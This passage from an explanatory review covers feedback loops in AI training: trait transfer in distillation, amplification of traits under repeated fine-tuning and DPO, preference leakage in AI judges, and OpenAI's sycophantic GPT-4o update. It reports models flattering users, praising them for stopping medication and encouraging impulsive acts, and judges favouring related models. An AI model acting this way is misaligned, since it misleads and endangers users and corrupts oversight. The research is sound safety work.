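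| Student | Rise in trait, ordinary training | Rise in trait, liminal training | Gain in mathematics, ordinary training | Gain in mathematics, liminal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.07 | 0.03 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.03 | −0.11 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | −0.14 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.32 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.32 | 4.14 | 23.9 | 25.4 |

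The trait figures are averages over training, because preferences sometimes rose sharply and then disappeared before the end. Most of the figures are small even with ordinary training, so the hardest test is the Gemma result, where the student still acquired almost a third of the trait. Llama lost 7.3 points of its gain in mathematics. The penalty applies to unwanted and useful changes alike, so a stronger penalty reduces both.

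Other defences were less consistent. Students often still acquired the trait when the researchers paraphrased the prompts in the training data. Freezing the student's early layers only partly reduced the trait, and the more layers they froze, the less mathematics the student learned. The penalty also worked less well when applied late in training, because the student had already begun to acquire the trait.

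## Repeated fine-tuning, preference training and AI judges

Most distillation experiments stop after training one student model. But developers can fine-tune models for many rounds, and between rounds people or other models may choose which outputs to train on. Those choices largely determine whether a trait stays at the same strength or grows.

### Copying and selection

If 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, a successor that copies those answers faithfully will also flatter the user in 20% of its answers.

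Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, users prefer flattery, and each round of training on their preferences doubles the ratio of flattering answers to other answers. The ratio starts at 1 to 4 and rises to 1 to 2, 1 to 1 and 2 to 1 over the first three rounds, so the share of flattering answers rises to 33%, 50% and 67%. After six rounds it is 94%. Users' taste for flattery does not grow stronger, but the share keeps rising because each round starts from the result of the one before.

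Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mainly trains a model to copy example answers. It uses the same loss as distillation from text, so the model learns to give each answer roughly the probability it has in the data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a way of selecting. Each training example has a prompt, a chosen answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. The loss is

−log σ(β[log(*p*(*y*⁺)/*p*ᵣ(*y*⁺)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻)/*p*ᵣ(*y*⁻))]),

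where *p* is the model in training, *p*ᵣ is a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. For a single pair, the loss keeps falling as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so there is no target at which training would stop.

If training on many pairs minimised the loss completely with β = 1, the odds of a trait would follow a simple rule:

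new odds = odds in the reference model × (odds in chosen answers / odds in rejected answers).

### Seven traits over repeated cycles

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, from May 2026, tested both kinds of training on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. (An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it changes nothing further.) It covered seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), contempt for humanity, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, expressed as reckless financial advice.

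A small set of examples gave the first model its trait. In each later cycle, the latest model wrote data to train the next one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait score was at least 15 points above the first model's. The researchers set the threshold that high to exclude noise in the scoring.

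There were three training settings. The first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers to personal questions. The second trained models on free-form documents, which simulated the model-written web text that ends up in a later model's training data. The third used direct preference optimization (DPO).

| Training setting | Starting point of each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
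| Documents | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| Documents | Previous model | No amplification |
| DPO | Initial model | Almost no amplification |
| DPO | Previous model | Reliable amplification of some traits |

Traits rarely grew under SFT, and when they did, the growth depended on small details of the setup. Faith in luck grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples and each later one on 30 or 40 answers. When the first model had trained on 26 examples instead, it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. More data made traits more stable, not stronger. When each cycle used 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in other runs it lasted for at least 20 cycles.

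The researchers then repeated SFT runs in which a trait had grown. With the same first model and new random seeds, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, it grew in only 1 of 170. This probably exaggerates how fragile the growth is, because many of the retrained first models never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify.

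In the DPO runs, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, as if users always preferred the newest version. When each cycle continued training the previous cycle's model, bliss grew strongly, and faith in luck also grew strongly in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew.

The rule for the odds helps explain why restarting made so much difference. Suppose the initial model shows a trait in 10% of answers and the first trained model shows it in 20%. The odds of the trait are then 2.25 times as high in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. If training continues from the 20% model, the next model shows the trait in 36% of answers and the one after that in 74%. If training restarts from the 10% model, multiplying its odds by 2.25 gives 20% again, so DPO reproduces the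 trait at the same rate instead of amplifying it.

Restarting may not fully prevent a trait from growing. The experiments used β values of 0.4 or less. With a smaller β, full training would multiply the odds by more than 2.25, so a trait could grow even after a restart. The runs stayed far from that point because they made only one pass through at most a few hundred pairs. In one restarted setup with a large dataset and a learning rate that never declined, the trait grew, but stopped growing after the second cycle.

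When a trait grew, the text usually got worse. One SFT model with an extreme faith in luck answered almost entirely in emojis. Under DPO, coherence scores mostly stayed high, but sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle. The researchers see this damage as a natural barrier to amplification, since developers would notice a broken model. Sycophancy is a worrying exception. In the SFT runs where it grew, the answers became repetitive but stayed superficially fluent, and they praised users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

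The study used small datasets, single-turn questions and only two model families. Its DPO tests also assume that the newest model always wins, whereas real users might stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. The researchers suggest testing whether SFT on a fixed, curated dataset between DPO rounds would limit such drift.

### Why political bias grew in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a less reassuring conclusion in *Bias Amplification*, although they used only SFT. In the main experiment, described in their 2024 preprint, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of every article by continuing the article's title and successive passages, and they trained the next generation on those versions. A separate classifier labelled the political leaning of each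 version.

Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after training on the balanced human articles and to 67.6% in the sixth generation of synthetic training, where it levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35%, so nearly all of the increase replaced left-leaning articles. The text also deteriorated, and by the tenth generation much of it was incoherent.

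The rise of 13.9 points after the first fine-tuning would fall just short of the 15-point threshold in the May 2026 study, although the two scales measure different things. Two features of the GPT-2 experiment also made the lean more likely to grow. GPT-2 always wrote its most likely next word, which favours whatever is already common, as happened with the classifier that labelled every healthcare worker a nurse. GPT-2 also leaned right from the start, so it turned even balanced data into right-leaning articles. In the May 2026 study, the researchers added the traits to the models and sampled their outputs at random.

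Wang and colleagues explain the growth with a simulation in which each generation gives more weight to the examples that its predecessor considered likely, which amounts to squaring their probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one. If 60% of the text leans one way, that share rises to 69% in the next generation and 84% in the one after. Without this weighting, the distribution stayed stable. The growth in the simulation therefore comes from selection, and the result applies to ordinary fine-tuning only if fine-tuning favours likely examples in a similar way.

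Keeping a random 10% of the human articles in every round prevented most of the decline in quality and reduced the right-leaning share to 41.9% by the tenth generation. In a second experiment, where the human articles were all centrist, the same remedy preserved quality, but the centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that preventing model collapse doesn't necessarily prevent bias from growing. But the rise in that experiment moved the model's output closer to its human data.

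### What repeated selection optimises

Users select training data even when nobody asks them to. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of those chosen pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens if each new model trains on such choices.

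In their model, a user sees *K* outputs and picks output *x* with a probability proportional to *e*^*r*(*x*), where *r*(*x*) is a "reward" that measures how much people like it. The next model fits the chosen outputs perfectly. If *K* is very large, then

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) × *e*^*r*(*x*) / (average of *e*^*r* over the current model's outputs).

If people like flattering answers twice as much as other answers by this measure, the odds of flattery double in each round, as in the first example. Fewer options slow the process: if 20% of answers are flattering at the start, the share after one round is 33% with unlimited options, 29% with four and 25% with two.

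The average of *e*^*r* rises in every round by at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × (variance of *e*^*r*) / (highest possible *e*^*r*).

Progress therefore continues as long as people like some outputs more than others. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average approaches the maximum and the variance falls to zero. If the first model has some chance of producing the best-liked outputs, only those survive, in the same relative proportions as at the start. Even outputs that people like almost as much disappear. An output with 95% of the top value of *e*^*r* loses half its share, relative to the best ones, about every 14 rounds.

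Repeated curation has an effect similar to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to earn high ratings while penalising departures from the original model. When each choice is among many options, *t* rounds of curation have the same effect as this training with a penalty of strength 1/*t*. The people running the loop don't need to know the reward or intend to optimise it.

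Real data limit the drift but don't remove it. If half of each round's data are original answers, of which 20% are flattering, and the other half are model answers curated in a way that doubles the odds of flattery, the share of flattering answers settles at about 37%. Without curation, the same mixture would bring the model back to 20%, as in Hardt's analysis. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the original data, but it applies only if curated output makes up less than 1/*K* of the training data, which is less than a quarter with four options.

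They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, a model generated 50,000 images and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes came to dominate the generated images. In another test, the reward was a classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

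The theorem assumes that preferences are honest and fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against malicious curation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extended the analysis to people whose tastes change as they use the model, and warned that preferences can drift while diversity collapses.

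### When an AI judge supplies the labels

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, giving a model a prompt and two answers and asking which is better. They can use the verdict to label the chosen answer in a DPO dataset, to provide a reward in training, or to decide which finished model to release. If the judge favours a particular style, each of these uses selects for it.

The risk is greater when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for the inflated scores that such a judge gives to a student model trained on that data. The student has learned its teacher's style, and the judge gives that style higher scores.

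In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, and the three teachers then judged these students against each other. The *preference leakage score* measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers in the comparison, as a percentage of that average. The researchers then average this excess over the two students. For example, a student that wins 61.8% of the time under its own teacher and 38.2% under the other has an average of 50%, so its excess is 23.6%.

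With students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on a Qwen model showed the same pattern. GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased despite their near-zero scores, because the comparison can't detect a style preference that both share.

The next table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students depended on the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the data.

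| Relationship | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The two middle results with inherited data are the most relevant to a chain of models. One model was trained on the judge's answers, and a second was trained on the first model's answers. The judge still favoured the second model almost as much as if that model had been trained directly on the judge's answers.

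Li and colleagues also trained students with DPO on each judge's choices between two existing answers. The score fell to 5.2%, so one round of AI preferences transmitted much less of the judge's style than SFT on the judge's own writing. The May 2026 results suggest that repeated rounds could have a different effect, but the study tested only one.

When asked to recognise their own students' answers, the judges barely did better than guessing, and often did worse. A small trained classifier told the three sets of students apart 82% of the time, so the students' style was detectable even though the judges couldn't identify it. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% in a test with a newer Gemini judge. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

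### Judges and their own families

An AI judge may often prefer answers from its own model family because it is biased or because those answers are better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge one another's answers, 9,312 times in all. Based only on how often each judge preferred its own family's answers, the Qwen judge seemed to have a 16-point bias and the Yi judge none, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. When the researchers instead compared how different judges rated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Across all four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7.

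Familiarity may explain much of this. On average, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured family effect by 61%. No judge rated its own answers, so the effect doesn't require a model to recognise its own work. Answer order was a larger problem, since judges changed their verdict in 55% of cases when the researchers swapped the two answers.

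Other recent tests have given conflicting results on how common family bias is. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harder on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in any of three families after controlling for quality and difficulty. On medical questions, every judge in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of that bias.

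Even a modest bias could matter if developers repeatedly train models on the verdicts. The average bias in *Who Judges Matters* corresponds to multiplying the odds of a win by about 1.3. If every round of training multiplied the odds of a family's style by that much, its share would grow from 20% to 36% in three rounds. This is only an illustration, because Awuni and colleagues measured judgements and did not train successor models on them.

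### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

The clearest case of user feedback strengthening a trait in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

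OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trial was not an independent check, because it measured much the same preference that the new reward had trained the model to satisfy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response.

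This was a single update, so it can't show growth over several generations. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and its account does not measure how much each change contributed. The account does document the first step of the loop, in which users rated a deployed model's answers and training on those ratings made the next version more agreeable than the company wanted.

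### A verbal habit across several models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful trait that lasted longer. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, and later models used it even more. The source was a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could select. In 76% of the datasets the company examined, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

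The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 67% of its mentions of goblins. As these mentions became more common under that personality during training, they increased at nearly the same relative rate in answers without it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Its explanation is that a reward favored answers with such mentions, and later training copied some of those answers. OpenAI did not measure the effects of the reward and the later training separately.

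GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had by then withdrawn the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

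## Detecting and interrupting the loop

OpenAI traced the goblins to one reward by comparing its models' answers across personalities and training datasets. A lender or hospital can investigate its own models this way only if it recorded what each model did at the time.

### What to record

Suppose the default rate in a group of borrowers rises from 10% to 14%. A recession might have caused the rise, or the lender's model might have caused it by moving half the group to a higher interest rate, at which 18% default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls the first kind of change external and the second internal. The features and outcomes alone can look identical in both cases. If the lender also recorded each borrower's score and interest rate, it can check whether defaults rose among borrowers who still paid the standard rate.

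| What to record | What the record is for |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | Comparing outcomes before and after a model changed |
| The score, as well as the decision | Estimating how the prediction itself affected the outcome |
| The action taken, including staff overrides | Separating the model's decisions from people's |
| The probability of that action, if chance played a part | Weighting cases correctly later |
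| Whether a labeller saw a suggestion, and their first answer | Measuring how far the suggestion moved the label |
| Who or what wrote a text, and when | Keeping human and synthetic data apart |

Organisations also need to save each case's features as they stood when the model scored it. In the LendingClub files that Mansouri used, rejected applications list the amount the person requested, while accepted ones list the loan amount, which the credit department may have reduced. A later model trained on both could treat this difference in record-keeping as a difference between borrowers.

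### Predicting from predictions

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, propose treating the old model's prediction as one more feature. The aim is to learn

*M*(*x*, *ŷ*) = the average outcome for cases with features *x* if the model predicts *ŷ*.

A developer who knows this function can insert a new model's predictions and see their likely effect before deployment.

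Measuring how predictions affect outcomes requires recording the predictions, but those records are often not enough. In Hardt's video example, suppose a video of quality *x* gets *x* + 0.5*ŷ* minutes of watch time, and retraining has settled on *ŷ* = 2*x*. Every record then fits three explanations equally well: watch time is 2*x*, *ŷ*, or *x* + 0.5*ŷ*. If a new model predicted 1 minute for a video of quality 1, these explanations would give forecasts of 2, 1 and 1.5 minutes, respectively. More records in which *ŷ* = 2*x* can't show which explanation is right. In an experiment with simulated feedback on census data, adding such predictions as a feature made forecasts of outcomes under a new model worse than leaving them out.

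The paper proves that the effect can be recovered under any of three conditions.

- *The predictions contain some randomness.* Two videos of equal quality then get different predictions, and the difference in their watch time reveals the effect. A small amount of noise was enough in the experiments.
- *The model is more complicated than the direct effect of the features.* If watch time rises with quality in a straight line but the predictions follow a curve, any curve in the watch times must come from the predictions.
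- *The predictions fall into separate classes.* Cases just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike but get different predictions, so comparing them gives the effect near the threshold.

The last two conditions don't require experimenting on people, but they require the effects of the features and the prediction to add up in a simple way, which the developer usually can't check. All three results assume that predictions change outcomes without changing who applies. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend updating a model in small steps, because the further a new model's predictions are from the old ones, the more the conclusions depend on assumptions.

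### Testing for feedback with noise

Developers may not know how a model could be influencing its own data. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, offer a test that doesn't require a theory of the mechanism. They add a small random number to each live prediction and check whether later predictions respond. Nothing else in the world depends on that number, so any response must be feedback. If the feedback is linear, its strength is

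β = covariance of the next prediction with the noise / variance of the noise.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the next predictions vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the feedback estimate β is 0.5/(0.25 × √100,000), or about 0.006, with 100,000 cases and about 0.06 with 1,000. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) explains that adding more noise makes the feedback estimate more precise but the published predictions worse. It also suggests subtracting the estimated feedback from later predictions.

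Wager and colleagues developed the test for a search engine's classifier, which engineers were about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. In the pilot study, they added artificial feedback to historical logs, and the method recovered the approximate shape of that feedback. The method hasn't been shown to detect a feedback loop that arose on its own.

Ordinary monitoring can miss feedback entirely. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) tested a common detector that flags rising error. It found none of the simulated feedback, partly because a self-fulfilling loop can lower a model's error. Another detector picked up the changes in the data but couldn't distinguish feedback from other causes.

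One detection method divides the range of a feature into blocks and assigns a prediction to each block, regardless of the model's output. It swaps the predictions after every 1,000 cases. If a prediction attracts more cases of the same kind, the number of those cases rises and falls with the swaps. In simulations without feedback, the method gave false alarms 0–20% of the time. It detected feedback added to loan data almost perfectly, except when the feedback was weakest, but failed on card-fraud data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraud. The method must start before the model reaches a stable point, because after that the model no longer changes its data. The main obstacle is that the method requires deliberately giving some people wrong predictions.

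### Where weighting fails

Once an organisation has recorded the probability of each decision, it can use *inverse-propensity weighting* to estimate outcomes for everyone. Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that the lender approves an applicant with features *x*. With *N* applicants, the estimated default rate is

(1/*N*) Σ *aᵢyᵢ* / *e*(*xᵢ*),

where *aᵢ* is 1 if the lender approved applicant *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that person defaulted. The weights, 1/*e*(*x*), are the ones that lenders use to reweight accepted applicants.

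Weights can't correct for applicants who have no chance of approval, such as LendingClub's applicants below 660. Suppose a lender always approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 10% default, and always refuses the other 200, of whom 60% would default. If all 1,000 received loans, 20% would default. The lender sees only 80 defaults, and reweighting its approved loans can't reveal the 120 that would occur in the refused group. If it approved 5% of that group at random, it would make ten loans and see about six defaults. Counting each of those defaults 20 times would give an estimate of about 120 for the whole group.

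The full requirement, given by Chen, Li and Mao (2025) in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, is that every combination of recorded *and unrecorded* features must have some chance of a label. A lottery that includes everyone guarantees this. The lender also knows the exact probability, so it doesn't have to estimate one from past decisions, and nothing a branch manager noticed can influence the draw.

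### An audit of 10,000 rejections

Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 applicants and then approves 2% of them at random, the low end of the range that Scarone and Baeza-Yates found useful for diagnosis. It makes 200 loans, each with a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. If the default rate is 30%, about 60 borrowers default, and the lender estimates 60 × 50 = 3,000 defaults among all 10,000. The standard error is

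√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.032,

or about three percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 24% to 36%. That is precise enough to tell a lender that breaks even at 20% that these applicants were too risky as a whole.

A random sample of 200 loans to rejected applicants is too small to identify a group of good borrowers among them. A group that makes up 5% of the rejections would get about ten of those loans, and with a default rate of about 30%, the standard error of the group's estimated rate would be 14 points. To reduce that error to three points, the lender would have to approve 200 of the group's 500 members and give each a weight of 2.5. Halving the standard error for all rejected applicants takes 800 loans, about 240 of which would default.

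If each loan is $5,000 and the lender loses half the amount in each default, the 60 defaults cost it $150,000, less the interest that the other 140 borrowers pay. The experiment also harms the borrowers who default, because their credit records get worse. But the 140 who repay get loans they would otherwise have been refused, and future applicants like them may too. The lender could reduce the harm by offering smaller loans, but it would then learn only how people repay small loans.

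In a larger operation, random exploration can lower the average score only modestly. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection with a million borrowers in each run, compared no random exploration with an 8% share over nine months. The expected score of the existing policy fell by $1.66 per decision in one simulated setting and $1.41 in another, or about half a percent in each. The comparison did not include cash collected, which is different from the score.

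### Exploration with a limit on losses

A lender can also make exploration part of its normal decisions. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, limit the share of bad loans in each round. Their method uses the model only for kinds of applicant whose outcomes the lender has seen often enough. If the model approves *n* of these and at most a share α₀ are bad, the lender may approve a further

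*n*(α − α₀)/(1 − α)

applicants from the unfamiliar kinds, where α is the overall limit. With *n* = 1,000, α₀ = 7.5% and α = 15%, it can explore with 88 loans. Even if all 88 default, the total is 163 bad loans out of 1,088, or 15%.

The fairness-aware version chooses these 88 partly by group, so that a group the lender has mostly refused makes up about the same share of the 88 as of all the unfamiliar applicants. The researchers tested it on California census data, with an income above $50,000 standing in for repayment. Over 40 rounds, the version with fairness measures in both parts earned an average of $74,100 per round, compared with $71,100 for a fair classifier that never explored and $75,700 for an ideal model with representative data. The gap between Black and white applicants in the share of good risks approved was 6 percentage points for the version with both fairness measures,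 11 for the classifier that never explored and 12 for the ideal model. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Two earlier exploration methods without a limit on bad loans lost money on average.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) illustrates a drawback of pursuing fairness when outcomes are missing. In its simulated lending market, the proposed method accepted riskier applicants than a comparison method with access to everyone's outcome, in order to keep the accepted and rejected populations similar enough to learn from.

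Exploration is useful in fraud detection too, where insurers learn the truth only about claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It proposes choosing claims with a probability proportional to their predicted risk, so a claim scored at 10% is still chosen a third as often as one scored at 30%. This means investigating some honest customers whom the usual method would have left alone, but the usual method investigates honest customers every time they fit an outdated picture of fraud. In simulations, models trained on claims chosen this way learned correctly, though the paper doesn't prove that they always will.

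### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

An organisation may already have the variation it needs if several people make its decisions. Suppose a bank assigns similar applicants at random to two loan officers, 1,000 each. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 60 default. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 120 default. The 200 extra approvals lead to 60 extra defaults. If the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict one did, about 30% of the applicants on whom they would disagree default.

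The officers' identity is an *instrumental variable*, which affects the decision but has no other connection with repayment. Chen, Li and Mao give a formula for the default rate in the whole population:

covariance of observed defaults with the officer / covariance of approvals with the officer.

In this example, the formula gives (0.12 − 0.06)/(0.80 − 0.60), which is again 30%. The formula is correct only if unrecorded differences in applicants' risk are unrelated to how much the choice of officer affects their chance of approval. If 50% of the 200 people both officers refused would default, the true default rate for the population is 22%. The paper calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

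It also derives ranges that need weaker assumptions. The lenient officer's records contain 120 defaults and 200 unknown outcomes, so the population's default rate must lie between 12% and 32%, a range that may be too wide to be useful. The ethical objection is that an applicant's chances depend on which officer they happen to get. The organisation doesn't add to that unfairness by studying it, but it shouldn't preserve the inconsistency just to collect data. The comparison also provides no information about people whom every officer refuses, or about a lender whose decisions are all automated.

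### Patients outside the model's influence

When decisions based on a model's scores change patients' outcomes, a hospital can keep a *hold-out set* of patients whose doctors don't see the scores. The doctors can still offer these patients every treatment. The hospital trains each new model only on the hold-out set, so the models continue to estimate the risk under ordinary care.

If the hospital in the earlier example has 1,000 patients per generation, withdrawing its alert would lead to 200 avoidable deaths in every second generation. Withholding the alert from 50 patients would show that the risk without it is still about 40%, but about ten of those patients would die when the alert could have saved them.

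*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines whether it can be acceptable to withhold a model's scores from some patients' care so that the model can be retrained. A clinical trial usually begins with real uncertainty about which treatment is better. A hold-out set lacks that justification once the model is known to help, because doctors are then withholding something useful. Patients also can't choose freely if they don't know that a score exists. But the alternatives also harm patients, because a model retrained without a hold-out set can become inaccurate for everybody, and one that is never updated gradually goes out of date.

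Asking for consent limits the training data to volunteers, who differ from other patients, so the model may be less accurate for the groups that volunteer least. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random gives patients in the same place the same care, but a few places may not represent the country.

Chislett and colleagues reach different conclusions about using hold-out sets for two real models. SPARRA estimates the risk that a person in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. General practitioners see the score monthly and consider it alongside much other information, so withholding it is unlikely to cause immediate harm, and a hold-out set could be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients every 15 minutes, and a patient may need immediate treatment to survive. The researchers consider a hold-out set for this model a gross violation of research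 ethics, even with consent. Recording treatments carefully and predicting the risk under each one may be the only acceptable approach for such a model, although they doubt that health systems yet collect good enough data.

### Labels without suggestions

Developers who pre-annotate data with a model can hide its suggestions for a random 10% of items. These items serve as a control group, like the one in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, and the difference between their labels and the rest shows how strongly the model influences annotators. The unassisted labels can also serve as test data, so that the model isn't scored against answers it suggested.

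The extra time needed depends on the task. At the speeds Choi and colleagues measured, experts took about 2.3 times as long without suggestions, so hiding 10% of them would add about 13% to the total time. Annotators who earn a fixed fee per item could fairly object to doing harder work for the same money, but the developer can solve this by paying for their time instead. A stronger objection is that when the label also guides someone's care, hiding the suggestion could let through a mistake it would have caught. In that case, the annotator can record an unaided answer first, then see the model's suggestion before making the final decision. Neither approach stops annotators from consulting a chatbot on their own, and a model they have used for months may already have changed their unaided judgement.

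### Few recommender remedies face a real loop

Recommender platforms can easily explore, and they have many other remedies. One is to divide an item's click rate by the chance that the user saw it, which would correct the position bias in the earlier example (3% / 0.3 = 10%).

Researchers know less about which remedies last. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* screened 347 papers for methods tested either on live users or in a simulation with repeated retraining. Only 24 qualified, 22 of them about recommenders. Fourteen of the 24 used only simulations, seven used only live tests and three used both. In Klimashevskaia and colleagues' survey of popularity bias, 115 of 127 studies had tested their methods offline without updating the model. Such tests can miss failures that appear only after several rounds. One study in the review found that a fairness measure in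 a social network's recommendations worked at first but later failed.

Even the 24 studies often measured the wrong thing for this purpose. Thirteen reported only performance (such as clicks), four only fairness, and seven both. Among the studies that relied on live tests alone, six of seven measured only performance. The review searched few databases, so it may have missed some work. It found no widely used simulator for comparing methods.

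### Keeping, checking and detecting synthetic text

For generative models, the simplest safeguard is an archive of human data that every new generation trains on. Developers need to record the date and source of each text, because a copy that a later model has rewritten no longer counts as human data. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) objects that keeping real data alongside synthetic data presupposes that developers can tell the two apart. That is a serious problem for new text from the web, but a reliable date is enough to identify human text saved before language models were common.

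A company can also log everything its models write, or add a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that a program can recognise later. Neither method identifies text from a competitor that doesn't log or watermark its models' output.

Another approach is to use synthetic data but first check it against something outside the model, for example by running generated code or testing a mathematical answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and a checker rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Of the answers that remain, 2.6% are wrong. If the checker is a related model that shares most of the generator's mistakes and rejects only 30% of the wrong answers, about 16% of the remaining answers are still wrong. Checking also favours subjects whose answers are easy to verify. It can't remove traits that a student model learns from correct answers, as students did from mathematics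 solutions in the subliminal learning experiments.

When nobody knows where a text came from, developers can try to detect synthetic content. SynthSentry scores a collection of texts by its variety of vocabulary, its share of rare phrases, and how much its predictability varies across three small language models. It then measures how much the collection differs from a sample of human writing.

| Test of SynthSentry | Result | Main limitation |
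|---|---|---|
| Telling human from generated documents | AUC of 0.81 to 0.97 across four small generators | 12 documents of each kind per test |
| False alarms, threshold meant to allow 5%, simple calibration | 0% to 21.1%, depending on the type of text | Mostly template text, not real documents |
| The same, threshold set on a separate sample | 4.4% to 6.7% | The same |
| Removing suspicious text before training | No gain, and a loss once too much was removed | The synthetic text had done no harm to begin with |

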